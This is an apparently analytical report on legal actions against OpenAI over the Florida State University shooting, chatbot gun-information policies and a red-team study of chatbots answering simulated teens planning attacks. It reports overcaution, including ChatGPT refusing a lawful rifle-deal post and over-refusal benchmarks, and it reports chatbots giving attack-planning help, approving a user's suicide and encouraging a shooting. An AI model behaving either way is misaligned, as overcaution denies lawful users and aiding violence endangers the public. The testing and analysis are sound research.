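Uthmeier, a Republican, announced a first inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026, covering child safety and national security as well as the shooting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG opens probe into ChatGPT alleging connection to FSU shooting* (2026). Twelve days later he announced a criminal investigation. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

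He was relying on Florida's law on principals. Anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that someone then commits or attempts is as guilty as the person who carries it out, even if the helper was somewhere else. The statute calls such a helper "a principal in the first degree", according to Liberty Nation (2026), an opinionated conservative site. So a person who helps with a murder can face the same sentence as the killer.

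Florida's standard jury instruction requires more than help. The helper must have consciously intended the crime to be committed, and must have done or said something that was meant to help and did help. A getaway driver who knows about the robbery meets that test, unlike a taxi driver who picks up the same robbers by chance. A jury can infer intent from the circumstances.

Uthmeier's hypothetical person would therefore be guilty only if he had the required state of mind. If a friend had received all of Ikner's messages that morning and calmly explained how to ready the shotgun, prosecutors could argue that he must have understood what Ikner planned and wanted to help. The friend could answer that he was careless, or that he thought Ikner was going to a range. If the jury believed him, he would not be guilty of murder. The hypothetical makes the case sound easier than it is because most people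 picture a friend who understood the plan.

The law does not treat a computer program as capable of criminal intent. ChatGPT answered because OpenAI had trained it to be useful, and nothing in its replies indicates a wish for anyone to die. To bring a criminal case, Uthmeier needs to charge a person, or a company that acted through one.

To convict a company of a crime, prosecutors usually have to prove that an employee committed the offence while doing the company's work and at least partly for its benefit. No one at OpenAI is publicly known to have read Ikner's messages before the shooting. The company says it identified his account after learning of the attack in late April 2025, and then gave the information to police. If no employee had heard of Ikner before the attack, none could have intended for him to kill anyone.

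Uthmeier might argue instead that OpenAI's managers knew some users would plan attacks and released ChatGPT anyway. Two unanimous US Supreme Court decisions suggest that this argument would fail. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's supporters. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it held that gun makers had not aided trafficking merely because they knew that some dealers sold to traffickers. Both were civil cases under federal law, so they do not bind a Florida criminal court. ChatGPT gave more direct help than Twitter did, since it wrote individual answers to the accused man's questions, but those answers do not supply the missing intent.

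Uthmeier has described the investigation more broadly, as a search for "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The last of these concerns negligence, and the charge that best fits is manslaughter by culpable negligence. In Florida, that charge requires something close to reckless disregard for human life, but it does not require intent to kill.

An earlier Florida case is a discouraging precedent for prosecutors. In 1999 the state charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company, with murder and manslaughter over the crash of a ValuJet plane in the Everglades that killed 110 people. Prosecutors dropped those charges two years later, and the company pleaded no contest to one count concerning hazardous waste. SabreTech's own workers had mishandled the cargo that burned. OpenAI is further removed from the deaths at Florida State, because another person allegedly chose to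 kill the victims.

The subpoena fits a negligence case better than a murder case. Uthmeier's office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on threats, self-harm and cooperation with police, along with lists of managers and staff. These could show what the company knew about the risk and how it decided to respond. But the published list of demands does not include records of whether OpenAI's classifiers flagged Ikner's account or a reviewer looked at it. Prosecutors may have asked for those separately. If a reviewer read the messages and took no action, the case against OpenAI would look much more like the one over Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI did not answer the Florida Phoenix's questions about its reporting system.

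No charges against OpenAI have become public. A murder conviction seems very unlikely unless the documents contain something extraordinary. The documents could still be useful in the civil cases, where plaintiffs don't have to prove that OpenAI intended for people to die.

### Florida's civil suit and proposed law

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Quartz (2026) called it the first state suit against the company over ChatGPT's design and safety. The suit has ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

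The state's main claim is that OpenAI told Floridians that ChatGPT was safe and reliable when it was not. Only a few paragraphs of the complaint concern the shooting, and the rest covers other matters, including bad tax advice, invented court decisions and children's data. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to help a killer, which makes this case much easier to win than a murder case. But the connection between the advertising and the deaths is weak. Nothing published suggests that Ikner relied on a promise that ChatGPT was safe, and the shooting of Morales and Chabba did not depend on their being OpenAI customers.

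The suit reached Judge Aileen Cannon's federal court in July, where Uthmeier asked to have it returned to Highlands County (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, arguing that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). He wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The ban on minors would not have affected Ikner, who was an adult, but third-party guardrails might have if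 their designers had tested long conversations in which an adult moves from expressing despair to discussing guns.

Earlier that September, Uthmeier had also proposed a new law. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, it would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship on companies whose chatbots participate in criminal activity. A monitor is an outsider who checks, usually for a few years, whether a company is keeping its promises to a court or regulator.

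The proposal looks like an admission that existing criminal law fits the case badly. How good it is depends on what "participate" means. If a company is liable whenever a criminal gets a useful answer, it will have reason to refuse everyone's questions about guns, locks, chemicals and cars. If it is liable only when it ignores clear signs of a plan or breaks a published safety policy, it could comply without treating every gun owner as a suspect. The monitors are the most promising part, because they could see the flags and internal tests that outsiders can't. Compensation would reach victims faster than a lawsuit, but it should still require some evidence that the chatbot made a difference.

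The legislature may not pass it. Orlando Weekly reported that an attempt led by Governor Ron DeSantis to ban companion chatbots for minors failed after the White House privately objected.

### The victims' suits

Vandana Joshi, Chabba's widow, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued the company and more than a dozen affiliates in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). By October, OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting.

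The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner as well as helped him. JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting* quotes one of their lawyers, Sellers, as saying that ChatGPT "befriended" Ikner, endorsed his view of himself as rational and helped convince him that violence can bring about change. None of the exchanges that reporters have quoted goes that far. Others among the more than 13,000 messages in the record may, but the plaintiffs will have to produce them.

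They also need to overcome Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online companies from liability for what other people post. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* quotes their argument that ChatGPT is not a "passive repository" of other people's information. That seems right, because OpenAI's model wrote the replies.

The First Amendment may be harder to overcome. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that Joshi has argued it does not protect OpenAI's conduct. The best precedent for her side is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and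 hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for other purposes.

### OpenAI's defence

In a statement quoted in Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026), OpenAI responded that ChatGPT gave "factual responses", that the information was widely available on the internet, and that ChatGPT "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". In court, the company also argues that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

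ChatGPT's answers do seem to have been mostly factual, but factual information can still help someone commit a crime. ChatGPT also did more than state facts. It predicted how much coverage a shooting at FSU would receive, offered to explore the subject further, and offered to tailor its firearm instructions to another model of gun. Such responses are ordinary for a helpful chatbot, but they make the comparison with an encyclopedia less convincing.

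A better argument is that the information was publicly available. The manual for a common shotgun explains its controls, and a student can find out when the student union is busy by walking in. The accused already had access to guns and knew the campus. If ChatGPT had refused his last question, he could probably have found the answer with a search engine in a minute or two. *Reason* calls it silly to suppose that the outcome depended on ChatGPT's answers. Whether it did matters a great deal in the civil cases, where the plaintiffs have to prove causation.

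But the availability of the information elsewhere helps a court decide only whether the help was necessary, not whether giving it was reasonable. A gun-shop clerk who explains how a shotgun works to a customer who has just talked about suicide and a shooting at his university has behaved badly, even if the customer could have read the manual.

The published record favours OpenAI on the third premise. In the quoted exchanges, Ikner did not tell ChatGPT of a plan and ChatGPT did not endorse one, whereas it spent hours approving of Shamblin's decision to die. This answers the charge that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting, but not the charge that it facilitated it.

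So the dispute is about the fourth premise. Reason makes a good case for OpenAI. Most people who consider suicide never shoot anyone else, and a student who asks what would happen after a shooting at FSU may be afraid of one. Every question in the table has an innocent explanation. The plaintiffs' best reply is that one person asked all of them in a single morning and ChatGPT answered them all.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that one ChatGPT user in 10 million is planning an attack, and that planners are 100 times as likely as other users to write a suicidal message on a given morning. A user who writes one then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a planner, which is still negligible. The same user then asks about a shooting at his own university, the busiest hours of a building there and how to fire a gun. If each of these questions were also 100 times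 as common among planners, and all the signs were independent, the chance would rise to about 90%. The signs are not independent, since a frightened student or a thriller writer might well ask several of these questions. But even if each question is only ten times as common among planners, given what came before it, the chance reaches 1 in 100.

A 1 in 100 chance is far too low to justify calling the police, but it is easily high enough for a chatbot to ask what is going on before it explains how a gun works, and for a person to read the conversation.

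A search engine could also assemble such a list from a user's history, and few people expect Google to report it to the police. But a chatbot uses the earlier messages to write its next reply. OpenAI says that it builds ChatGPT "to understand people's intent", which is in tension with the claim that nobody could have known. The company can reasonably answer that understanding what a user wants from a reply is easier than detecting a plan he is hiding.

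A model can usually read the current conversation, but it may have only fragments of older ones, depending on its memory features. In September 2024 Ikner told ChatGPT that he was talking online to a 15-year-old girl, and it warned him about the law. Six months later it helped him with inappropriate messages to an online girlfriend, apparently without connecting the two conversations. OpenAI stored both, so its systems could have connected them by scoring the account as a whole, though scoring every account this way would somewhat reduce other users' privacy.

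### Which safeguard would have mattered

A referral to police on the day of the shooting would probably have come too late. The most alarming questions came in the two hours or so before the attack, the last of them three minutes before it. Reviewers would have had to find the conversation, assess it, identify the user and contact police in Tallahassee. They might have had more success acting on the previous year's messages about suicide and McVeigh, but those contained no known threat, and many troubled young men write similar things.

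The prosecutors' crisis protocol would have worked faster. Ikner had expressed suicidal thoughts that morning, so his first question about using a gun should have triggered it, even if nobody suspected a plan to hurt others. ChatGPT would then have withheld the firearm instructions, talked to him about the danger he was in and told him how to get help. He might have switched to a search engine, but the protocol would have interrupted him at least an hour before the attack if the gun questions came early enough, and it would have inconvenienced other users very little.

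The prosecutors' first request would have done less, because it concerns illegal modifications, purchases without a background check and untraceable guns. The published exchanges don't cover any of these. The gun came from his family, and he asked how to use it, as any new owner might.

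## Which gun information a chatbot should refuse to give

Before the prosecutors asked for chatbots to withhold some information about guns, a white paper called *Artificially Assisted Gun Violence* had made a similar request in more detail. Krystal LoPilato and four colleagues at Everytown for Gun Safety, a large American group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, wrote the paper, which is dated 26 September 2026. It recommends what chatbots should volunteer as well as what they should refuse to say. Gun-rights writers attacked it within days.

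### Everytown's recommendations

The white paper reviews incidents of gun violence in which chatbots played a part, patterns in chatbots' dangerous answers, and the companies' policies on guns and suicide. Such a review can show that chatbots have given harmful answers, but not how many deaths refusals would prevent, because nobody records the cases in which a user gave up after a chatbot refused.

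Knighton (2026), in *Now Everytown Is Going After AI Chatbots*, reproduced Everytown's summary on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms. Everytown wants chatbots to refuse "specified types of unsafe information related to firearms" and to enter a crisis protocol when a user who has recently discussed guns shows violent or suicidal intent. It also wants companies to have people review such conversations, strengthen referral procedures, be open about their policies, and audit them. The prosecutors probably drew on this list, since their five safeguards follow it closely.

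The prosecutors left out two of Everytown's ideas, at least as the Associated Press reported the letters. One was to encourage users to report dangerous answers about guns, which would cost little and would catch failures that a company's own tests miss. The other was to have chatbots offer safety information. A gun-rights blogger, Huffman (2026), in *Putting a Thumb on One Side of the Debate*, quoted Everytown's examples. Chatbots would:

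- tell new owners to keep a gun unloaded and locked up
- point first-time buyers to training courses that cover gun law, safe handling and the risks of keeping a gun at home
- explain why people in acute distress should be separated from guns, and where to store a gun outside the home for a while
- explain extreme risk protection orders, with which a court temporarily takes guns from a dangerous person
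- tell people who fear a violent partner about court orders that bar the partner from having guns
- describe ways to defend a home without a gun
- give accurate statistics and research on gun violence

This list may prevent more deaths than the refusals would. In research funded by the US National Institute of Justice, Jillian Peterson and James Densley found that 77 per cent of mass shooters between 1966 and 2019 had bought at least some of their guns legally. More than 80 per cent of those who carried out shootings at primary and secondary schools had stolen guns from family members. Refusing to explain ghost guns would not have affected most of these attackers, but parents who learned to lock up their rifles might have stopped a few.

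### What the three categories cover in law

The prosecutors' three categories (illegal modification, purchase without a background check and untraceable guns) seem to be examples rather than a complete list. In the letters, as quoted by ABC News, the prosecutors also complain that chatbots give "tactical advice or assistance with planning attacks", which is a much wider subject.

Only the first of the three is illegal by definition. Federal law requires a background check when a licensed dealer sells a gun, but not when a private owner sells one to another resident of the same state. About 20 states require checks on at least some private sales. A man in Texas can lawfully buy his neighbour's shotgun without a check, while in Colorado the sale would have to go through a dealer.

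Federal law also lets most people who may own a gun make one for their own use without a serial number, if a metal detector can find it. More than a dozen states restrict this. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that requires serial numbers on some kits for building guns at home.

The coalition still has good reason to worry about home-made guns. American police submitted about 27,000 suspected ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. But a chatbot that refused every question about private sales or home-made guns couldn't tell the buyer in Colorado that he needs a background check. Chatbots should always be allowed to explain what the law requires.

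### Six hard questions

The invented questions below show how far the law settles what a chatbot should answer.

| Question | Law | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A father asks how to keep a pistol away from a toddler | Legal everywhere, and many states require safe storage | Answer fully, even during a crisis protocol |
| A hunter asks which rifle suits deer | Legal, though states regulate seasons and ammunition | Answer |
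| A hobbyist in Texas wants to finish a rifle from a kit | Legal there, but some states require a serial number | Explain the law and how to get a serial number, but leave out the machining steps |
| A novelist asks how her character makes a pistol fire automatically | Writing the scene is legal, but the conversion is a federal crime for almost everyone | Help with the scene and the consequences, but give no working method |
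| A man asks whether he needs a background check to buy a neighbour's shotgun | Depends on the state | Ask which state he lives in, then explain |
| A man who has just threatened his former colleagues asks when the nearest gun shop opens | Legal | Refuse, and start the crisis protocol |

The last question is the most dangerous of the six in context, but a chatbot that refused only a list of forbidden subjects would answer it, because it is the most innocent by itself. The novelist's request sounds dangerous even though her purpose is harmless. The chatbot cannot verify that purpose, and a working method would be equally useful to someone who only claims to be a novelist.

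Companies need a short list of instructions that a chatbot gives to nobody. For everything else, the chatbot should decide based on the conversation. Instructions for converting a gun to automatic fire belong on the list. The lawful users who need them are mostly licensed manufacturers, who have better sources than ChatGPT, and a novelist loses very little without them.

The kit is harder to decide. The hobbyist in Texas is doing nothing wrong, and most gun owners who work on their guns at home are replacing a spring or refinishing a stock, which doesn't make a gun untraceable. A chatbot should help with that work. It could reasonably withhold the steps that turn an unfinished part into a working gun, since it usually can't verify that the person asking is legally allowed to own one. The hobbyist could fairly object, though he can still use the seller's instructions. Withholding the steps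 is also less useful because the same information is easy to find elsewhere, as OpenAI argues about the Florida State shooting.

### What the companies' rules say

Companies revise their rules often, so the table gives the date of each version. It covers four of the ten recipients.

| Document | Date | What it says about guns |
|---|---|---|
| Google, generative AI prohibited use policy | December 2024 | Bars instructions for getting illegal or regulated goods, without naming guns |
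| Meta, acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models | April 2025 | Bars uses related to "guns and illegal weapons" |
| Anthropic, usage policy | September 2025 | Bars producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring weapons |
| OpenAI, usage policies | October 2025 | Bar "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons |
| OpenAI, commerce policies | September 2026 | Exclude guns, ammunition and accessories from its shopping features |

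OpenAI's weapons rule is far too broad. This is a larger fault than its failure to mention firearms, which led the prosecutors to call it vague. Read literally, the rule forbids answering a hunter's question about hunting, because hunting is weapons use, or a neighbour's question about buying a shotgun, because that is procurement. ChatGPT answers questions like these, so the rule can't be meant literally. Meta's rule is also too broad, and would seem to prohibit a hunting-safety app built on Llama. Anthropic's rule comes closest to what the prosecutors want because it restricts only illegal acquisition of weapons, but its ban on modifying weapons would still cover fitting new sights to a gun.

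The prosecutors are therefore right that users can't tell from OpenAI's rule what ChatGPT will refuse. A clearer rule would help gun owners as much as prosecutors. It would list the few things the company always withholds, such as how to convert a gun to automatic fire, and explicitly allow questions about lawful ownership, hunting, repair and storage.

### OpenAI's October restrictions

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced more specific limits, due to begin within weeks, that combine fixed categories with attention to context. ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This is the right approach to the man who asks about the gun shop. It might also have changed the answers that the accused Florida State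 gunman received. But Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has not defined warning signs, so nobody outside the company can tell whether suicidal messages and questions about a campus shooting would count.

The other limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", OpenAI writes (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, or compare in detail how much harm attacks did.

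Some of this is reasonable, since many school attackers have studied earlier attackers. But how a killer got his gun is central to nearly every argument over gun law. People on either side who want to know whether a background check would have stopped a particular shooting will have to look elsewhere. OpenAI could have withheld information about tactics and equipment and still answered that question.

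Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent. Many American teenagers hunt legally, usually after a safety course. Refusing to tell a 16-year-old how to check that a rifle is unloaded would make him less safe. OpenAI restricts only information that could be misused, which would allow an answer, but a model might still refuse.

Adults may run into the teenagers' limits too. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as behaviour, and an adult it mistakes for a teenager has to confirm their age through Persona, a verification company. OpenAI has not published how often it makes this mistake.

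### The case from gun owners

Gun-rights writers accept some of this. Knighton wrote that Everytown is not wrong to be concerned and that gun owners should talk with the AI industry. He linked his daughter's ChatGPT account to his own so that he would be alerted if she talked about self-harm, and he wants such features to go further if they respect privacy. Huffman found some good content in the white paper but thought Everytown had gone too far. In April, Bearing Arms (2026) compared suing a chatbot's maker over a shooting with suing a gun maker, but acknowledged limits to the comparison.

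Knighton objects mainly to the word "violence", because self-defence is violent but lawful and he doesn't trust Everytown to distinguish it from crime. Any classifier has to deal with this problem. A woman who writes that she will shoot anyone who breaks into her house at night is describing something most states allow, unlike a man who writes that he will wait outside someone else's house to shoot them. Both say they intend to use a gun, so a carelessly built classifier would flag both. Gun owners also fear that police will hear about such messages, which is the subject of Edwards's article.

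A related objection concerns who decides what a chatbot should tell people. Everytown wants companies to take advice from police and gun violence prevention experts, and to give more weight to "credible sources". The passage Huffman quotes does not mention firearms instructors, hunters or gun dealers, and its link for statistics leads to Everytown's own data site. Rob Romano, a critic Huffman cites, complained that Everytown would send people to gun training it sells. Everytown's existing chatbot, AskEverytown, answers from the group's own research. That seems fair, because visitors know whose chatbot it is. A ChatGPT user would not know that an advocacy group had helped choose the sources.

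A wider group of advisers would keep most of Everytown's list. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, promotes locked storage and has worked with a suicide prevention charity on material for gun shops. Good evidence also supports the warning about keeping a gun at home. David Studdert and colleagues followed 26 million Californians and found in 2020 that men who owned handguns were about eight times as likely as other men to kill themselves with a gun. How often guns protect their owners is much more disputed, so a chatbot that answers every question about home defence by recommending alternatives would be taking a side.

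### Do chatbots lean against guns?

The evidence of existing political bias is mixed. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2026), described a December study that asked chatbots whether various gun policies save lives. All of them agreed or strongly agreed that "red flag" laws (extreme risk protection orders) and background checks on private sales do. The research is less settled than those answers suggest, which should concern supporters of these laws too. But most of the chatbots disagreed that gun buybacks save lives, and at least one expressed doubt that banning assault weapons would, whereas a model trained simply to favour gun control would have endorsed all four policies.

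Bearing Arms' *How AI May Undermine Second Amendment Rights* (2026) reported that nearly all the AI systems in another test wrongly said that Australia's homicide rate fell after the country confiscated many guns in 1996 and 1997. Bearing Arms worries that such answers will discourage people from buying guns for self-defence. The example is weaker than it looks, because Australia's homicide rate was clearly lower by 2010 than in 1996, so the chatbots were right about the direction over the longer period. They would be wrong to say that the confiscation caused the fall, because researchers still disagree about that. Bearing Arms attributed the answers mostly to what chatbots find on the internet, which is a more plausible cause than a company's instructions.

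### The AmmoLand refusal

The best-known complaint that a chatbot refused to help a lawful business comes from AmmoLand, a gun news site that publishes daily deals. The gun-rights group JPFO reposted the opening of AmmoLand's account as *ChatGPT Refused AmmoLand Gun Deal Post One Day After Everytown’s AI Report* (2026). ChatGPT completed an article about an ammunition deal on 24 September, but on 29 September it refused to help with a post about a deal on a rifle, the H&R T48. OpenAI's updated commerce policies are also dated 29 September.

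AmmoLand's complaint is fair. Advertising a rifle is legal, and a dealer who sells one must run a background check, so the refusal protected nobody. It also seems to go further than OpenAI's commerce policies, which exclude guns from the company's own shopping features but, as JPFO's page describes them, do not forbid users to write about guns for sale. Other large technology companies also keep guns out of their shopping services, and OpenAI may have excluded them only to avoid the legal trouble of selling a regulated product in 50 states.

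In October, *Did OpenAI Change What ChatGPT Will and Won't Do Because of Everytown?* (Knighton, 2026) raised the possibility that Everytown caused the refusal. The only evidence for this is the timing, which is weak evidence. Everytown dated its paper Saturday 26 September, and AmmoLand counts from Monday the 28th. OpenAI would have had to read the paper, change its policy and alter the model's behaviour within three days at most. Large companies rarely move that fast, although Everytown could have shown OpenAI a draft earlier.

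Chance could easily explain it as well. A chatbot may answer the same request differently on different days, and these two requests were different, since one concerned ammunition and the other a rifle. If ChatGPT refused one gun deal in 20 at random, a site that asked once a day would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one refusal in a week. AmmoLand could have tested its theory by sending the rifle request and the old ammunition request 20 times each. Without such a test, the incident shows that ChatGPT sometimes refuses lawful gun businesses, but not why.

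### How often models refuse harmless requests

Such mistakes are well documented, and researchers call them over-refusal. OR-Bench, a test that Justin Cui and colleagues presented in 2025, consists of 80,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. They tried it on 32 models. Models that refused more prompts from a separate, harmful set generally refused more of the harmless ones too. This supports the gun owners' fear that a company under pressure to block more will block carelessly.

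But training can ease this trade-off. In *FalseReject* (2025), Zhehao Zhang and colleagues assembled 16,000 similar prompts on 44 subjects. They found that models still often refused harmless ones, but further training on good answers to such prompts greatly reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe overall.

OpenAI's researchers took another approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Older training taught a model to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it, which works badly when the same question could come from a hobbyist or a criminal. The newer method grades the model's answer, rewarding helpfulness and penalizing dangerous detail, so the model learns to give the safe part. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, trained this way, was both safer and more helpful on such questions than an earlier model trained to refuse.

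That method works for the questions about the kit and the novel, which call for partial answers. It works less well for the man asking about the gun shop, because no detail in the answer is dangerous. The model has to respond to what he wrote earlier.

None of these tests focuses on guns, and companies have since replaced the models tested. An audit of gun safeguards should therefore include a few hundred lawful questions from hunters, dealers, instructors and worried relatives, and report how many the chatbot refused. Otherwise, a company could pass by refusing to discuss guns at all. According to published accounts, the prosecutors asked for audits but did not ask for them to test lawful questions.

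### Speech law and a company's own limits

A state law requiring these refusals would raise First Amendment problems, because courts generally treat facts and instructions as speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is meant and likely to produce imminent lawless action. That test fits instructions poorly, since a neutral explanation of how to convert a pistol doesn't advocate anything. In the case about the manual for contract killers, the appeals court relied heavily on the publisher's intent to help criminals.

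A federal law on explosives takes a similar approach. It makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the learner plans to use it for one. The law doesn't ban manuals as such. A similar law for chatbots would be closer to the crisis protocol, which begins only after a user has shown intent, than to a block on whole categories of information. It would still be hard to apply, as in Florida's criminal investigation, because software doesn't know things in the way a criminal statute requires.

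States have more room to regulate files that operate a machine. Since 2018 New Jersey has made it a crime to give the digital files for printing a gun to anyone without a manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, has fought the law in court for years. A chatbot's explanation of gunsmithing in English is closer to a book than those files are, although in the Setzer case Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

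The First Amendment binds only the government, so it doesn't stop OpenAI from limiting its own product. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to carry can themselves be protected speech. So a state that ordered ChatGPT to answer all lawful gun questions might lose in court too. AmmoLand's practical remedy is a competing chatbot.

The First Amendment allows officials to criticise companies and try to persuade them, but not to coerce them by threatening to use official powers to suppress speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the NRA had plausibly alleged that a New York regulator violated the First Amendment by pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. As reported, the prosecutors asked for meetings in their letters and made no threats, which is permissible. A prosecutor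 would break the rule by hinting that an investigation would go better if a company stopped discussing lawful gun sales.

Requiring a chatbot to give safety advice would raise a different question, because the government would be compelling speech. A Maryland county requires gun shops to hand out leaflets on suicide prevention and conflict resolution, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2024 because the leaflets were factual and uncontroversial. Advice to lock up a gun would probably pass the same test, but Everytown's item on alternatives to guns for home defence might not.

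### Bragg and the 3D printing companies

Bragg, the coalition's co-chair, has tried this kind of persuasion before. In March 2025 he wrote to Creality, a large Chinese maker of 3D printers, asking it to install software that recognises gun parts and to remove gun designs from its file-sharing service. That summer, after his office had approached Thingiverse, a popular website for sharing printable designs, he announced that the site would use automated detection to remove gun files.

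Thingiverse already banned weapons, so Bragg was asking it to enforce its own rule with a tool that can compare one file with another. Creality had a harder job, because a printer has to detect a gun part from the movements that make it, and many harmless brackets and tubes look similar. In its letter of June 2026, 15 months after Bragg's, the coalition again asked Creality for blocking technology, which suggests that the company had not done what he wanted. By then New York had passed its law on printers.

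The agreement with Thingiverse shows that a company may act on a letter, but not that fewer people now print guns, since a file removed from one site can reappear on another. Like Thingiverse, most AI companies already have a rule against helping people make weapons, but they can't enforce it by matching fixed files, because a chatbot writes a new answer each time. Bragg's record suggests that the prosecutors will do best by asking for something narrow that the companies already claim to do. Refusing to give working instructions for conversion devices and ghost guns would meet that standard, unlike a ban on explaining private sales.

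## Tests of how chatbots respond to users planning attacks

The lawsuits describe how chatbots answered a few people who later killed themselves or allegedly killed others. To learn how often a chatbot would help someone plan an attack, or whether one company's chatbot is safer than another's, researchers have to send the same messages to many chatbots. The best-known test of this kind is *Killer Apps*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published with CNN on 11 March 2026. It covered ten chatbots, nine from companies that later received the prosecutors' letters and one companion app, Replika. It did not include Grok, the chatbot on X.

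### Eighteen scenarios and 720 answers

The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and ran the tests between 5 November and 11 December 2025. They used nine scenarios in the United States and nine in Ireland, according to MEXC's *Popular chatbots become ‘willing accomplices’ in violent attacks* (2026), a repost of an article by the news site Rappler. The scenarios reflected real kinds of attack, including school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues.

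In each scenario, the user sent two messages that suggested a motive, one asking for help with a place, and one asking for help with a weapon. In an example from Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, the user complained about bullies and asked about famous school shooters. He then asked for a map of a particular school and for somewhere to buy a gun nearby, without ever saying that he was planning an attack.

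The researchers ran each of the 18 scenarios twice on each chatbot. Each scenario included two requests for help, so they collected 72 answers per chatbot and 720 in all. They counted an answer as assistance if it gave actionable information, such as a weapon, a shop or a target's location, and as a refusal if the chatbot explicitly declined and gave nothing usable. A third category covered attempts to help that were irrelevant or too vague to use. They also recorded whether the chatbot tried to discourage the user.

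Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that, on average, the chatbots gave actionable help in about 75 per cent of answers and discouraged violence in 12 per cent. The results varied widely between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Gave actionable help | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | |
| Meta AI | 97% | |
| ChatGPT | 61% | Occasionally discouraged violence |
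| My AI (Snapchat) | At most 46% | Refused in 54%, briefly and without discouragement |
| Claude | At most 32% | Refused in 68%, discouraged violence in 76% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika | More than 80% on average | Character.AI encouraged violence in seven answers |

The figure for the last five comes from subtracting the other chatbots' share from the overall average. By the same calculation, Claude gave nearly two-thirds of all the answers in the study that discouraged violence. The other nine chatbots discouraged it in about 5 per cent of their answers.

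Claude and My AI refused in different ways. Claude declined to say where to buy knives in Dublin because the user's questions had moved from revenge to school stabbings to a map of a school, and it also gave crisis contacts. My AI responded to a question about guns by saying it could not provide information about buying them. It might have given a hunter the same answer, but the researchers sent no messages from hunters, so these results don't show whether My AI recognised a threat or simply avoids the subject.

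Character.AI, playing a character from a Japanese animated series, was the only chatbot that explicitly encouraged violence, which it did in about one answer in ten. It suggested shooting a health insurance executive, and a notice that the content had been filtered appeared only afterwards. Across all ten chatbots, encouragement made up 1 per cent of answers and practical help made up three-quarters. The prosecutors complain of both, but *Killer Apps* is much better evidence of practical help than of encouragement. Its four-message conversations were too short to produce the kind of encouragement that Shamblin received after months with ChatGPT.

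### The companies' objections

OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards, according to *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and that some of its answers had been appropriate. Meta said it had fixed the problem and was improving its AI's ability to recognise intent behind harmless-looking questions. It also said it had contacted police around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, but did not say how many of those reports came from its chatbot rather than its social networks. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, MobileSyrup reported. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers, which is a weak answer because telling users that a character is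 invented does not stop the character from recommending a shooting.

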